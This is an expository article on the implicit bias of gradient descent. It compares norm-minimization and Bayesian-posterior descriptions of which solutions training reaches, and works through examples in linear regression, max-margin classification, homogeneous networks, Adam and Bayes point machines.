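# Implicit biases of gradient descent that neither a norm nor prior volume explains

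## Why training has to choose among solutions, and two ways to describe the choice

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, when no explicit penalty favours them. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that networks in practical use often have far more parameters than training examples, a condition known as overparameterization. Many parameter settings then fit every example exactly. These settings are called interpolating solutions, and two of them can disagree on every input outside the training data.

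A good fit is therefore weak evidence about performance on new data. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed this with logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. They trained its 785 parameters on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones, and it classified new images well. When they gave the same images random labels, the model fitted those perfectly too, but its predictions on new images were worthless. Some preference among solutions is also unavoidable in principle. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, recall the "no free lunch" theorem, under which every rule that turns m examples into a yes-or-no predictor has a data distribution where a perfect predictor exists but the rule's expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2N). Here N is the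 number of possible inputs, and when it is much larger than m, the bound is close to the 1/2 error rate of random guessing.

In practice the preference comes from gradient descent and its variants. Gradient descent starts from some initial setting w and repeatedly replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where the loss L measures the misfit between outputs and examples, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, or step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which w moves continuously according to dw/dt = −∇L(w). Theorists often prove results for gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. Both rules contain only a term for the fit, yet they end at particular interpolating solutions.

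We can try to identify these endpoints with two kinds of static description, which refer to the set of solutions and not to the course of training. One is to find a quantity, usually a norm, that the endpoint minimizes among all interpolating solutions. The other is to place a probability distribution over parameter settings and predict that training ends where most of the probability lies among the settings that fit the data. The smallest overparameterized problem is simple enough to compare the two by hand.

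### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a linear model has two parameters and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The model predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so there are infinitely many interpolating solutions, the points on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, such as (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the input, (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)·(1, 2), which is a multiple of (1, 2) everywhere. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can therefore only move along the line through the origin and (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step halves the error, and the parameters move through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) towards (1, 2), the only interpolating solution on that line.

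Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the same argument for any linear regression with more unknowns than examples. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the iterates can reach only points that differ from the start by such a combination. Exactly one of these points is a solution, and it is the solution closest to the start in Euclidean distance. As long as the loss goes to zero, gradient descent reaches this solution whatever the step size, even if each gradient is computed from a random subset of the examples. Momentum, a common way of speeding up gradient descent, doesn't change the solution either if the start is zero. The solution does depend on the start. From (4, 0), gradient descent on the example equation ends at (4.2, 0.4).

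### The endpoint as the minimum of a norm

A norm measures the size of a vector. It scales with the vector, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms (the triangle inequality). The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), is about 2.24 at (1, 2) and larger at every other solution, such as 3.16 at (3, 1) and 5 at (5, 0). Gradient descent from zero thus finds the minimum-norm solution, even though the loss has no term that favors a small norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that if one adds such a term, the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², and lets λ shrink to zero, the minimizer converges to the same solution. In the example, the penalized solution is (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ).

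Vardi describes the general goal as finding a function R such that, whenever gradient flow reaches zero loss, its endpoint minimizes R among all parameter settings with zero loss. For linear regression, R is the distance from the initial parameters. With such an R, theorists can characterize where training ends without tracing the whole run, and can apply existing guarantees about how well small-norm predictors generalize.

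The right R depends on how the parameters enter the model, even when the available predictions stay the same. Zhao considers the example equation (with 1 in place of 5) after writing each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and running gradient flow on the u's. The nonnegative solutions are the same as before, but the chain rule now makes each weight's speed proportional to its current size. The second weight, whose input is twice as large, grows at twice the relative rate. With 5 restored and both weights starting at 0.0001, the flow ends near (0.016, 2.492), and as the starting value shrinks, the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5). That point minimizes the ℓ1 norm |w₁| + |w₂|, which is 2.5 there and 3 at (1, 2).

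Deeper products of this sort lead to quasi-norms, which obey the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. The ℓ1/2 quasi-norm of a vector is (√|w₁| + √|w₂|)². It gives size 1 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but size 4 to their sum. It also gives (5, 0) a smaller size than (1, 2), 5 compared with 5.83, so it strongly favours vectors with zeros. Vardi reports that in classification, linear networks built from k diagonal layers move towards predictors that maximize the margin (the distance to the nearest training example) measured in the ℓ2/k quasi-norm.

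Even for linear models, the norm description sometimes fails. Steepest descent generalizes gradient descent by measuring the length of each step in some other norm. Gunasekar and colleagues found that it ends at the solution closest to the start in that norm if the norm comes from a quadratic form, but not in general. In their example with the ℓ4/3 norm and three unknowns, the endpoint changes with the step size and differs from the minimum-norm solution even as the steps become infinitely small. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) establishes only an approximate match with the minimum-norm solution, and only for data of sufficiently high dimension. Even when a norm correctly predicts the endpoint, it may not explain why that solution generalizes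 well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) notes that gradient methods often reach the minimum-norm solution of a linear model, but that the size of this norm does not predict performance on new data.

### The endpoint as a draw from a posterior

The second description begins with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that doesn't depend on the training data. A common choice is the standard Gaussian, which draws each weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prior volume of a function, or of a kind of function, is the probability that parameters drawn from the prior produce it. Conditioning the prior on fitting the training data gives the posterior, which excludes settings that don't fit and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

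*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies guess and check, the most direct way to sample from a posterior. The method draws a setting from the prior, checks whether its training loss is below a small threshold, and draws again if it is not. The first setting to pass is an exact sample from the posterior. For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, with a tolerance of 0.1 on either side, about one guess in 340 passes. Some tolerance is necessary because an exact hit has probability zero; the posterior on the line itself is the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Guess and check is impractical for training large models because it needs far too many guesses, but it is useful as a comparison because it involves a prior and data without any training dynamics.

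Smith and Le gave an early account of neural network training in terms of volume. They used the Occam factor, which is roughly the fraction of the prior parameter space consistent with the data. It is larger for a broad minimum of the loss, where the weights can shift without spoiling the fit, than for a sharp one. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and they proposed that the resulting noise drives the parameters towards minima that combine a low loss with a large Occam factor. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes the more general claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of different neighbourhoods in parameter space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. The volume hypothesis is narrower. It holds that, among solutions that fit the training data, those that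 generalize well fill most of the volume. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) find that the hypothesis's accuracy depends on the amount of training data.

Every solution of the example equation has the form (1, 2) + z·(2, −1)/√5, where z is the signed distance along the line from (1, 2). The squared length of this vector is 5 + z². A standard Gaussian prior has density proportional to e^(−‖w‖²/2), so the posterior density along the line is proportional to e^(−z²/2), a Gaussian centred at (1, 2) with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is therefore (1, 2), where gradient descent from zero stops. This is also the point of highest posterior density, because Gaussian density falls as the norm rises. Bernstein (2022), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, explains that the same correspondence holds for a Gaussian process, which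 is a Gaussian distribution over functions. For noise-free data, its posterior mean is the minimum-norm function that passes through the data points.

### Mass, sample and average

The claim that gradient descent does what Bayesian inference does, at least in linear regression, can mean several things. The endpoint of gradient descent might lie in a region that holds most of the posterior's mass, resemble a typical posterior sample (the kind of setting that guess and check returns), or equal the posterior average. With two unknowns the difference is small, since a posterior sample lies on average only 0.8 from (1, 2).

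For d = 10,000 unknowns and n = 100 independent equations, written Xw = y, gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is again the posterior mean under the standard Gaussian prior. The equations determine w in 100 directions and leave 9,900 free. In each free direction, a posterior sample differs from ŵ by an independent standard Gaussian amount. The squared distance from ŵ is then a sum of 9,900 terms that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √9,900 ≈ 99.5. In general, it grows as √(d − n).

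Samples hardly vary in their distance from ŵ. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on Bayesian computation, derives that distance from the centre of a Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.71 in any high dimension. Nearly all posterior samples therefore lie between 97 and 102 away from ŵ, and the chance that one comes within 95 is less than one in a billion. The density is highest at ŵ, but the amount of space at distance r grows as r to the power 9,899, so almost none of the probability lies near the centre. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) illustrates the effect by counting the neighbours of a box around the peak, which has 2 in one dimension, 8 in two, and 3^D − 1 in D dimensions. The mass of the posterior forms a thin shell centred on ŵ. Averaging over the shell gives ŵ, just as averaging over all points on the Earth's surface gives a point near the planet's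 centre.

The gap affects predictions as well as parameters. Suppose the true weights are drawn from the prior. Then ŵ has length around 10, and a typical posterior sample has length around 100. On new inputs, the sample's expected squared error is exactly twice that of ŵ, because given the data, the true weights and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior, and ŵ is that posterior's mean.

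Gradient descent finds the posterior average in this problem because it starts at zero. If it starts from a random draw w₀ from the prior, it ends at the solution nearest to w₀, which is w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀). This solution keeps w₀'s components in the 9,900 free directions, so it is an exact posterior sample. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) draw on this procedure, called "sample-then-optimise", in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*. The prior-based description therefore fully describes which solution gradient descent chooses in linear models, as long as it accounts for the starting point.

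He and colleagues also show how the match fails for neural networks. In the limit of infinite width, the functions that randomly initialized networks compute follow a Gaussian process, whose kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Gradient flow on the squared error then corrects these functions according to a second kernel. The trained network is a posterior sample only if the two kernels are proportional, and they are not when all layers of an ordinary network are trained. Training only the last layer restores the match. He and colleagues propose another remedy that also restores it, which is to add to each network a fixed random function that supplies the missing variance.

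Outside linear models, the average of a set of solutions need not be a solution. For example, suppose a model predicts with the product w₁w₂ and the target is 1. Every solution (a, 1/a) has a mirror image (−a, −1/a) with the same density under a Gaussian prior, so the average parameter setting is (0, 0), whose product is 0. The average of the products, however, is 1. For such models, the useful comparison is therefore with the average of the predictions over the posterior. In a matrix factorization, where the model multiplies several matrices together, this is the average of the product matrix.

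Alexander and colleagues separate results about posterior averages from results about single draws. They regard single draws as closer to ordinary practice, since training produces one parameter setting. A theorem about averages can hold while a typical draw performs badly, and in linear regression gradient descent can agree with either the average or a typical draw. For models harder to analyze than a single equation, we therefore have to ask separately whether some norm or quasi-norm predicts where gradient descent ends, and whether the posterior is concentrated there, so that guess and check would probably return something similar. If it isn't, we also have to ask whether the endpoint is at least the posterior's average.

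## Gradient descent on separable data converges to the maximum margin

Linear regression problems with enough unknowns have exact solutions with finite weights, but classification problems usually don't, because the standard losses keep falling as the weights grow. A linear classifier gives an input x the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. The training data are linearly separable if some w gets every label right. Flipping the sign of every input with label −1 turns this condition into w·xₙ > 0 for every example. The logistic loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−w·xₙ)) over the examples. If w separates the data, 2w gives the same labels at a lower loss, so no finite w is a minimum. The labels depend only on the direction w/‖w‖, so the implicit bias is in the direction gradient descent converges to.

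For a w of length 1, the margin is the smallest value of w·xₙ. The max-margin classifier is the direction with the largest margin, and it can be found by solving a minimum-norm problem. Let ŵ be the shortest vector with ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example. Rescaling ŵ to length 1 gives a margin of 1/‖ŵ‖, so the shortest vector that meets this condition has the largest margin. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) finds ŵ, and the examples with ŵ·xₙ exactly 1 are its support vectors. For the three examples (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 1), ŵ is (0.5, 0.5) and the margin is about 1.41. The first two examples are support vectors, and the third lies twice as far from the boundary.

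### The theorem and its proof

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent finds this direction without any term for the norm or the margin in the loss. They assume that:

- the data are linearly separable;
- the loss ℓ(u) of an example with u = w·xₙ is positive, decreases to zero, and is smooth, so that its slope changes at a rate of at most β;
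- the slope has an exponential tail, meaning that −ℓ′(u) approaches a multiple of e^(−u) as u grows (or of e^(−au) for some positive a, which rescaling the inputs reduces to the same case);
- the step size η is below 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix.

The logistic loss meets the conditions on ℓ. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

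where the residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Since log t grows without limit, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

The proof first shows that the weights do not converge to any finite value. Let w* be any vector that separates the data, so that w*·xₙ is positive for every example. The inner product of w* with the gradient is the sum of ℓ′(w·xₙ)(w*·xₙ) over the examples. Every term is negative because ℓ′ is negative, so the gradient is nonzero at every finite w. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with small enough steps, drives the gradient towards zero. Therefore w·xₙ must go to infinity for every example, which means that the weights grow without limit and the loss goes to zero.

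When w is far from the origin, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. With an exponential loss, example n adds a multiple of e^(−w·xₙ)xₙ to each update. In the three-example problem, at w = 10ŵ, the exponential factor is e^(−10) for the two support vectors and e^(−20) for the third example, which is about 22,000 times smaller. At 20ŵ, the third example's factor is almost 500 million times smaller than the support vectors'.

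So nearly all later movement is a combination of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients, and because the weights grow without limit, this movement eventually becomes much larger than the starting point and the early steps combined. After rescaling so that the nearest example has w·xₙ = 1, the limit is a nonnegative combination of examples in which only those with w·xₙ = 1 have a nonzero coefficient. These properties are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the SVM problem, the analogue of a zero gradient for a problem with constraints. The SVM problem is convex, so only its solution satisfies them. In the example, ŵ is a quarter of the sum of the two support vectors.

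The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. When the weights are gŵ, g increases at a rate proportional to e^(−g), so g grows like log t. To make the argument rigorous, Soudry and colleagues substitute ŵ log t into the update rule. This term changes by about ŵ/t between steps t and t + 1, which cancels the leading part of the gradient. The remaining increments shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, except in degenerate datasets where some support vector has coefficient zero.

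This argument depends on the loss having an exponential tail. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses with polynomial or heavier tails did not lead to the max-margin classifier. They also extend the theorem to several classes, where the limit is the multiclass SVM. The usual way of adding a constant term b to the classifier, as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, changes the result slightly because gradient descent then minimizes ‖w‖² + b², while the standard SVM minimizes only ‖w‖².

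### The loss falls quickly and the direction settles slowly

The training loss falls as 1/t, but the direction and the margin approach their limits as 1/log t, with an additional factor of log log t for the direction in degenerate datasets. Halving the remaining error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a million to a trillion, because log(t²) = 2 log t.

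The starting point can also matter far longer than the theorem might suggest. As in linear regression, the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the inputs never changes. With 10,000 weights, 100 examples and a start drawn from the standard Gaussian, this part has a length of about 99.5. If ŵ has length 1, then ŵ log t has a length of only about 28 after a trillion steps, and the weight vector still points mostly in the direction of its random start. The two parts reach equal length after roughly 10^43 steps. Starting at zero avoids this problem, but the weights still converge only logarithmically in the remaining directions.

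A run stopped at any practical time has therefore only partly converged to the max-margin direction. If the maximum margin is known, it is easy to check how close the run has come. Dohmatob (2020), in *Implicit bias of any algorithm*, proved that any separating unit vector, found by any method, is within 2√s of the max-margin direction, where s is the fraction by which its margin falls short of the maximum. For example, a unit vector with 99% of the maximum margin is within 0.2 of the max-margin direction.

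Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network, which their theorem doesn't cover, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, mostly before epoch 400, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem explains how this can happen in a linear model. If the max-margin classifier gets an image wrong, w·x is negative for that image and grows in size like log t. The loss on that image therefore grows too, even while the number of wrong images falls. So a rising validation loss is poor evidence that the classifier is getting worse.

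In the linear case, a norm does explain the implicit bias. Gradient descent converges to the direction of the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm among all those with w·xₙ ≥ 1 on every example, and the starting point and step size don't affect this limit. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, recall that a vanishing penalty on ‖w‖² leads to the same direction, just as it leads to the minimum-norm solution in regression. The norm depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the largest margin in the ℓ1 norm when the steps are small.

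### Steps too large for the loss to fall steadily

The bound on the step size guarantees that each step lowers the loss. For the average logistic loss on inputs of length at most 1, any step size η below 8 is enough. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extended convergence to the maximum margin to any constant step size. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, point out that this result requires non-degenerate data and that the constants in its bounds grow exponentially with η. The norm still predicts the limit, but the theorem gives little information about when a run with large steps gets near it.

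Most later work is about how fast the loss falls. With a large step size η, the loss at first oscillates, as it does in neural networks at the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers near 2/η. Once the loss drops below about 1/η, it decreases at every step. Earlier work had bounded the length of the oscillating phase by a multiple of η/γ², where γ is the maximum margin. For two-dimensional data, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't depend on η. During the oscillating phase, the weights repeatedly jump over the low-loss region, which widens with distance along the max-margin direction. Each jump therefore has to be large, and it multiplies the weights' component in that direction by at least 1 + γ². This component is already proportional to η after the first step and can never exceed roughly η/γ,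 so the number of jumps has a limit that doesn't depend on η.

Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the same holds in any dimension. Wen, Wen and Teng disproved this in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026). They showed that for n examples in d dimensions and a small enough fixed margin, the longest possible oscillating phase grows as (log η)^(min(n, d) − 2). In their simulations with three examples in three dimensions, the loss kept oscillating even after every example was classified correctly, because two examples alternately dominated the updates. Gong and Li independently proved an upper bound on the phase's length that is also a power of log η, with an exponent that depends on the margin and the rank of the data.

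These worst cases require a different dataset for each step size. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) shows that, on a fixed dataset, some fixed number of steps, at most 4n/γ² + 1, reaches any target loss if η is large enough. As η grows, the gradient descent weights divided by η approach those of a version of the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that adds misclassified examples to the weights until every example is classified correctly.

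The perceptron stops at a separating direction, which needn't have a large margin, so a tiny loss after a few large steps doesn't imply a large margin. In the three-example problem, the first step of gradient descent from zero on the average logistic loss moves the weights to η/2 times the mean of the examples, which is (5/3, 1). With η = 100, this step classifies every example correctly and brings the loss below 10^(−50), but the margin is 1.20, 15% below the maximum. The gradient is now so small that changing the weights by even 1% would take more than 10^49 further steps. In theory the weights still converge to the maximum margin, but a run of any feasible length would end at the direction of the mean.

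Step sizes that increase during training can make the loss, the margin or both converge faster. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss can fall exponentially under a simple increasing schedule, without any oscillation. For the margin, Dohmatob cites a result of Ji and Telgarsky in which aggressive step sizes bring both margin and direction to their limits at rate 1/t, which is much faster than 1/log t. The same norm describes the limit in that case, and a practical run can get close to that limit.

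### Deep networks reach a stationary point of the margin problem

Part of the linear theory also holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters θ by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li compare parameter settings of different sizes by their normalized margin, which is the smallest product of label (±1) and output on the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L.

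Lyu and Li studied gradient flow on homogeneous networks, and gradient descent with suitably small steps on smooth ones. Their analysis starts once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the true normalized margin shrinks to zero. Any direction that the parameters approach satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing ‖θ‖² subject to each output, multiplied by its ±1 label, being at least 1. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that under gradient flow the parameters do converge to a single direction.

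Convergence is again slow. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent. After 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, nearly seven times as much.

The larger difference from the linear case is that the margin problem is no longer convex, so a point that satisfies the KKT conditions may not be a global minimum or even a local one. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that gradient flow on fully connected linear networks of any depth converges to the direction of a global optimum, so the Euclidean norm of the parameters explains the outcome there too. For ReLU networks, the paper gives a counterexample with two hidden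 units and two training examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1.

Suppose the first unit starts out active on both examples with a positive output weight, while the second starts out active on neither. The second unit then always has zero gradient, so it never changes. The first has to classify both examples alone, and since they point in nearly opposite directions, it can rely only on their small shared component. The limit, scaled to give outputs of 1, has a squared norm of 8. If each unit handled one example, a squared norm of 3.88 would be enough, so the network ends with about half the normalized margin it could have. The limit isn't a local optimum either, because making slight use of the second unit would lower the norm. Vardi and colleagues note that the ratio between the two norms grows without bound as the examples approach opposite directions.

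The failure persists under small changes to the data and has a positive probability under random initialization, though in this example that probability is low. If the units' initial weights point in random directions, about 0.6% of starts meet the conditions, allowing the two units to swap roles, and the share shrinks as the examples get closer to opposite. Larger networks are also more likely to have some unit active on each example. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Chizat and Bach that margin maximization holds for infinitely wide two-layer networks. At finite width, Vardi and colleagues guaranteed a local optimum for two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights if every hidden unit has a nonzero input on every training example, but that optimum may not be global.

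Their results also show that the quasi-norm description of diagonal linear networks doesn't always hold. If a three-layer network starts with all weights at 1 and trains on the single example (1, 1), symmetry keeps the predictor's two coordinates equal, so it converges to the direction of (½, ½). The ℓ2/3 quasi-norm of (½, ½) is about 1.41, while (1, 0) gives the example the same margin with a quasi-norm of 1. A random start would almost never be exactly symmetric, so this case mainly shows that a general theorem must account for the starting point and can't rely on the quasi-norm alone.

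### Networks that are only approximately homogeneous, and other optimizers

Most networks in use aren't homogeneous, because they have bias terms, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks whose deviation from homogeneity grows more slowly than their output. As the parameters grow, such a network increasingly resembles a homogeneous one. Once the training loss is small enough relative to the deviation, the normalized margin rises almost steadily and the parameters converge in direction. If the gradients are also regular enough, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem for the corresponding homogeneous network. The results hold for gradient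 descent with any constant step size η, as long as the loss at some point falls below a threshold proportional to 1/η.

Bias terms, residual connections and several simplified forms of attention meet the conditions. Normalization layers and softmax attention don't, because their outputs stay bounded however large the parameters become. The theory therefore doesn't cover standard transformers. Where it does apply, it guarantees only a stationary point, as in the homogeneous case.

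Large language models are also rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, a common alternative, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million epochs on a small two-dimensional dataset and found that it didn't approach the Euclidean max-margin classifier. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that which margin Adam maximizes, if any, depends on the learning rate schedule. The result applies to smooth homogeneous networks whose parameters converge in direction with the loss going to zero. On these networks, a learning rate that decays faster than t^(1/L − 1) leads to a stationary point for the margin in the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any parameter).

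No single norm describes the bias of Adam with a constant learning rate in linear networks with more than two layers. For networks with one unit per layer, Gronich and Vardi proved that if Adam always converges in direction to a KKT point for minimizing a reasonably regular function R of the parameters, then R is constant, so it has the same value for every solution. For wider linear networks, they proved the same for convex functions, which include the square of every norm. The gradients shrink about as fast as Adam's running average discounts old ones, so early gradients have a lasting effect on how Adam scales each parameter. In the long run, Adam maximizes a Euclidean margin in which each parameter has its own weight, but these weights depend on the course of training, so training from two starting points on the same data can lead to different norms and different classifiers.

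## The maximum-margin classifier compared with the Bayes point

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero converges to the posterior mean. On separable data, it converges to the max-margin direction. We can ask whether this direction is also a centre of the posterior, or at least whether it labels new inputs the same way as most of the posterior.

The version space is the set of classifiers that label every training point correctly. For a linear classifier, each example x (with its sign flipped if its label is −1) rules out every weight vector w with w·x ≤ 0, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The remaining weight vectors form a convex cone. A 0–1 likelihood is 1 for weights that label the training data correctly and 0 for all others, so the posterior is the prior restricted to this cone. A standard Gaussian prior favours no direction, so the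 posterior probability of a set of directions is the share of the version space that it fills.

### Three predictors from one posterior

There are three natural ways to label a new input x with a posterior over linear classifiers:

- The Gibbs classifier draws one w at random from the posterior and returns the sign of w·x.
- The Bayes classifier returns the label that the majority of the posterior gives to x.
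- The Bayes point returns the sign of w̄·x, where w̄ is the posterior's centre of mass.

Guess and check is a way of running the Gibbs classifier. The majority vote is the benchmark because, as *Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) proves, no method has a lower average error if the true classifier is drawn from the prior. However, the vote takes a lot of computation, and usually no single linear classifier reproduces it. Strictly, the Bayes point is the single classifier that best matches the vote, and the paper uses the centre of mass to approximate it. The paper shows that for spherical Gaussian inputs and a correct prior, the average errors of the Bayes point and the centre of mass differ by at most 0.11, and that the difference vanishes as the posterior narrows.

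The vote's advantage over a random draw depends on how divided the posterior is. Suppose the prior is correct and a share p ≥ 1/2 of the posterior gives x the majority label. The vote is then wrong with probability 1 − p. A random draw is wrong when it and the true classifier label x differently, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The random draw's error (the Gibbs error) is therefore between one and two times the vote's (the Bayes error). If the prior is wrong, the vote can do worse than a random draw, but its error is at most twice as large, because at least half the posterior is wrong whenever the vote is wrong.

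### When the centre of mass agrees with the vote

The Bayes point classifier averages the outputs w·x over the posterior and then takes the sign, while the vote takes the sign of each output and then goes with the majority. The two agree on x when more than half the posterior lies on the same side of the hyperplane w·x = 0 as the posterior mean w̄. This always holds if the posterior is point-symmetric about w̄. It also holds in two dimensions under a Gaussian prior, where the version space is a wedge and w̄ lies on its bisector, because the bisector lies on whichever side of a line through the origin contains more of the wedge.

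In three dimensions, the Bayes point can already disagree with the majority of the version space. A small version space with three walls is nearly a flat triangle. A line through its centroid and parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the area. If the line moves slightly towards that side, the centroid falls inside the smaller triangle, which still has less than half the area, so the Bayes point gives the minority label. For the n-dimensional version of a triangle, the smaller piece cut off by a plane through the centroid has a share of (n/(n + 1))ⁿ, which falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows.

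It can't fall any lower. Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021), in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*, use a result from convex geometry and voting theory, a weighted form of Grünbaum's inequality, to bound the error of the Bayes point. The result says that any half-space containing the centre of mass holds at least 1/e of the probability, under two conditions. The distribution must have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is a concave function), and its support must be a convex set with positive volume. A Gaussian restricted to a version space meets both. So wherever the Bayes point is wrong, at least 1/e of the posterior is wrong too, and averaging over inputs gives

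Bayes point error ≤ e × Gibbs error.

The classifier must also be linear in its weights, though it may apply any fixed nonlinear transformation to the input first. A multilayer network doesn't meet this condition because its output is not linear in its weights.

This bound allows the Bayes point to have 2.7 times the error of a random draw, and doesn't show when it is better. The vote helps most when individual draws are often wrong but on different inputs. For example, if 40% of the posterior misclassifies each input, the Gibbs error is 40% and the Bayes error is zero. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the Bayes point gets the same benefit as long as it rarely disagrees with the vote.

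### A quadrant in which the two centres lie far apart

If the training points are (10, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1, a classifier fits them exactly when w₁ > 0 and w₂ > 0, so the version space is the open first quadrant. Guess and check succeeds on one try in four, and the directions it returns are uniformly distributed between 0 and 90 degrees. The posterior mean of each weight is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the Bayes point is (0.80, 0.80), at 45 degrees. The max-margin classifier has the direction of the shortest w with 10w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, which is (0.1, 1), at 84.3 degrees.

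The difference comes from the lengths of the inputs. Herbrich and colleagues note that, for a w of length 1, the margin on an example is the distance from w to that example's wall multiplied by the length of the input. If all inputs have the same length, the max-margin classifier is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space, and the support vectors are the examples whose walls the ball touches. In the quadrant, distance to the wall of (10, 0) counts ten times as much as distance to the other wall, so the max-margin classifier is only 5.7 degrees from the wall of (10, 0).

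Replacing (10, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the version space and the Bayes point unchanged, but moves the max-margin classifier to 45 degrees, where it coincides with the Bayes point. Replacing (10, 0) with (100, 0) instead moves the max-margin classifier to 89.4 degrees. In two dimensions, the max-margin classifier and the Bayes point always coincide when the inputs have equal length, because the centre of the largest ball in a wedge is on the bisector. In higher dimensions, they can differ even when the lengths are equal if the version space has an irregular shape.

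Being off-centre raises the max-margin classifier's expected error here. Suppose new inputs point in every direction equally often and the true classifier is a draw from the posterior. Two classifiers θ degrees apart then disagree on a fraction θ/180 of inputs. The expected error is 12.5% for the Bayes point, 16.7% for a random member of the version space, which is what guess and check finds, and 22.0% for the max-margin classifier, which is the limit of gradient descent.

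The Bayes point also depends on a choice of units, through the prior, so neither centre is determined by the data alone. Suppose we divide the first coordinate of every input by ten, including inputs that arrive after training. The training points become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both classifiers are at 45 degrees in the new units. In the old units, both now point along (0.1, 1). The max-margin classifier already pointed in that direction, so the change moved only the Bayes point.

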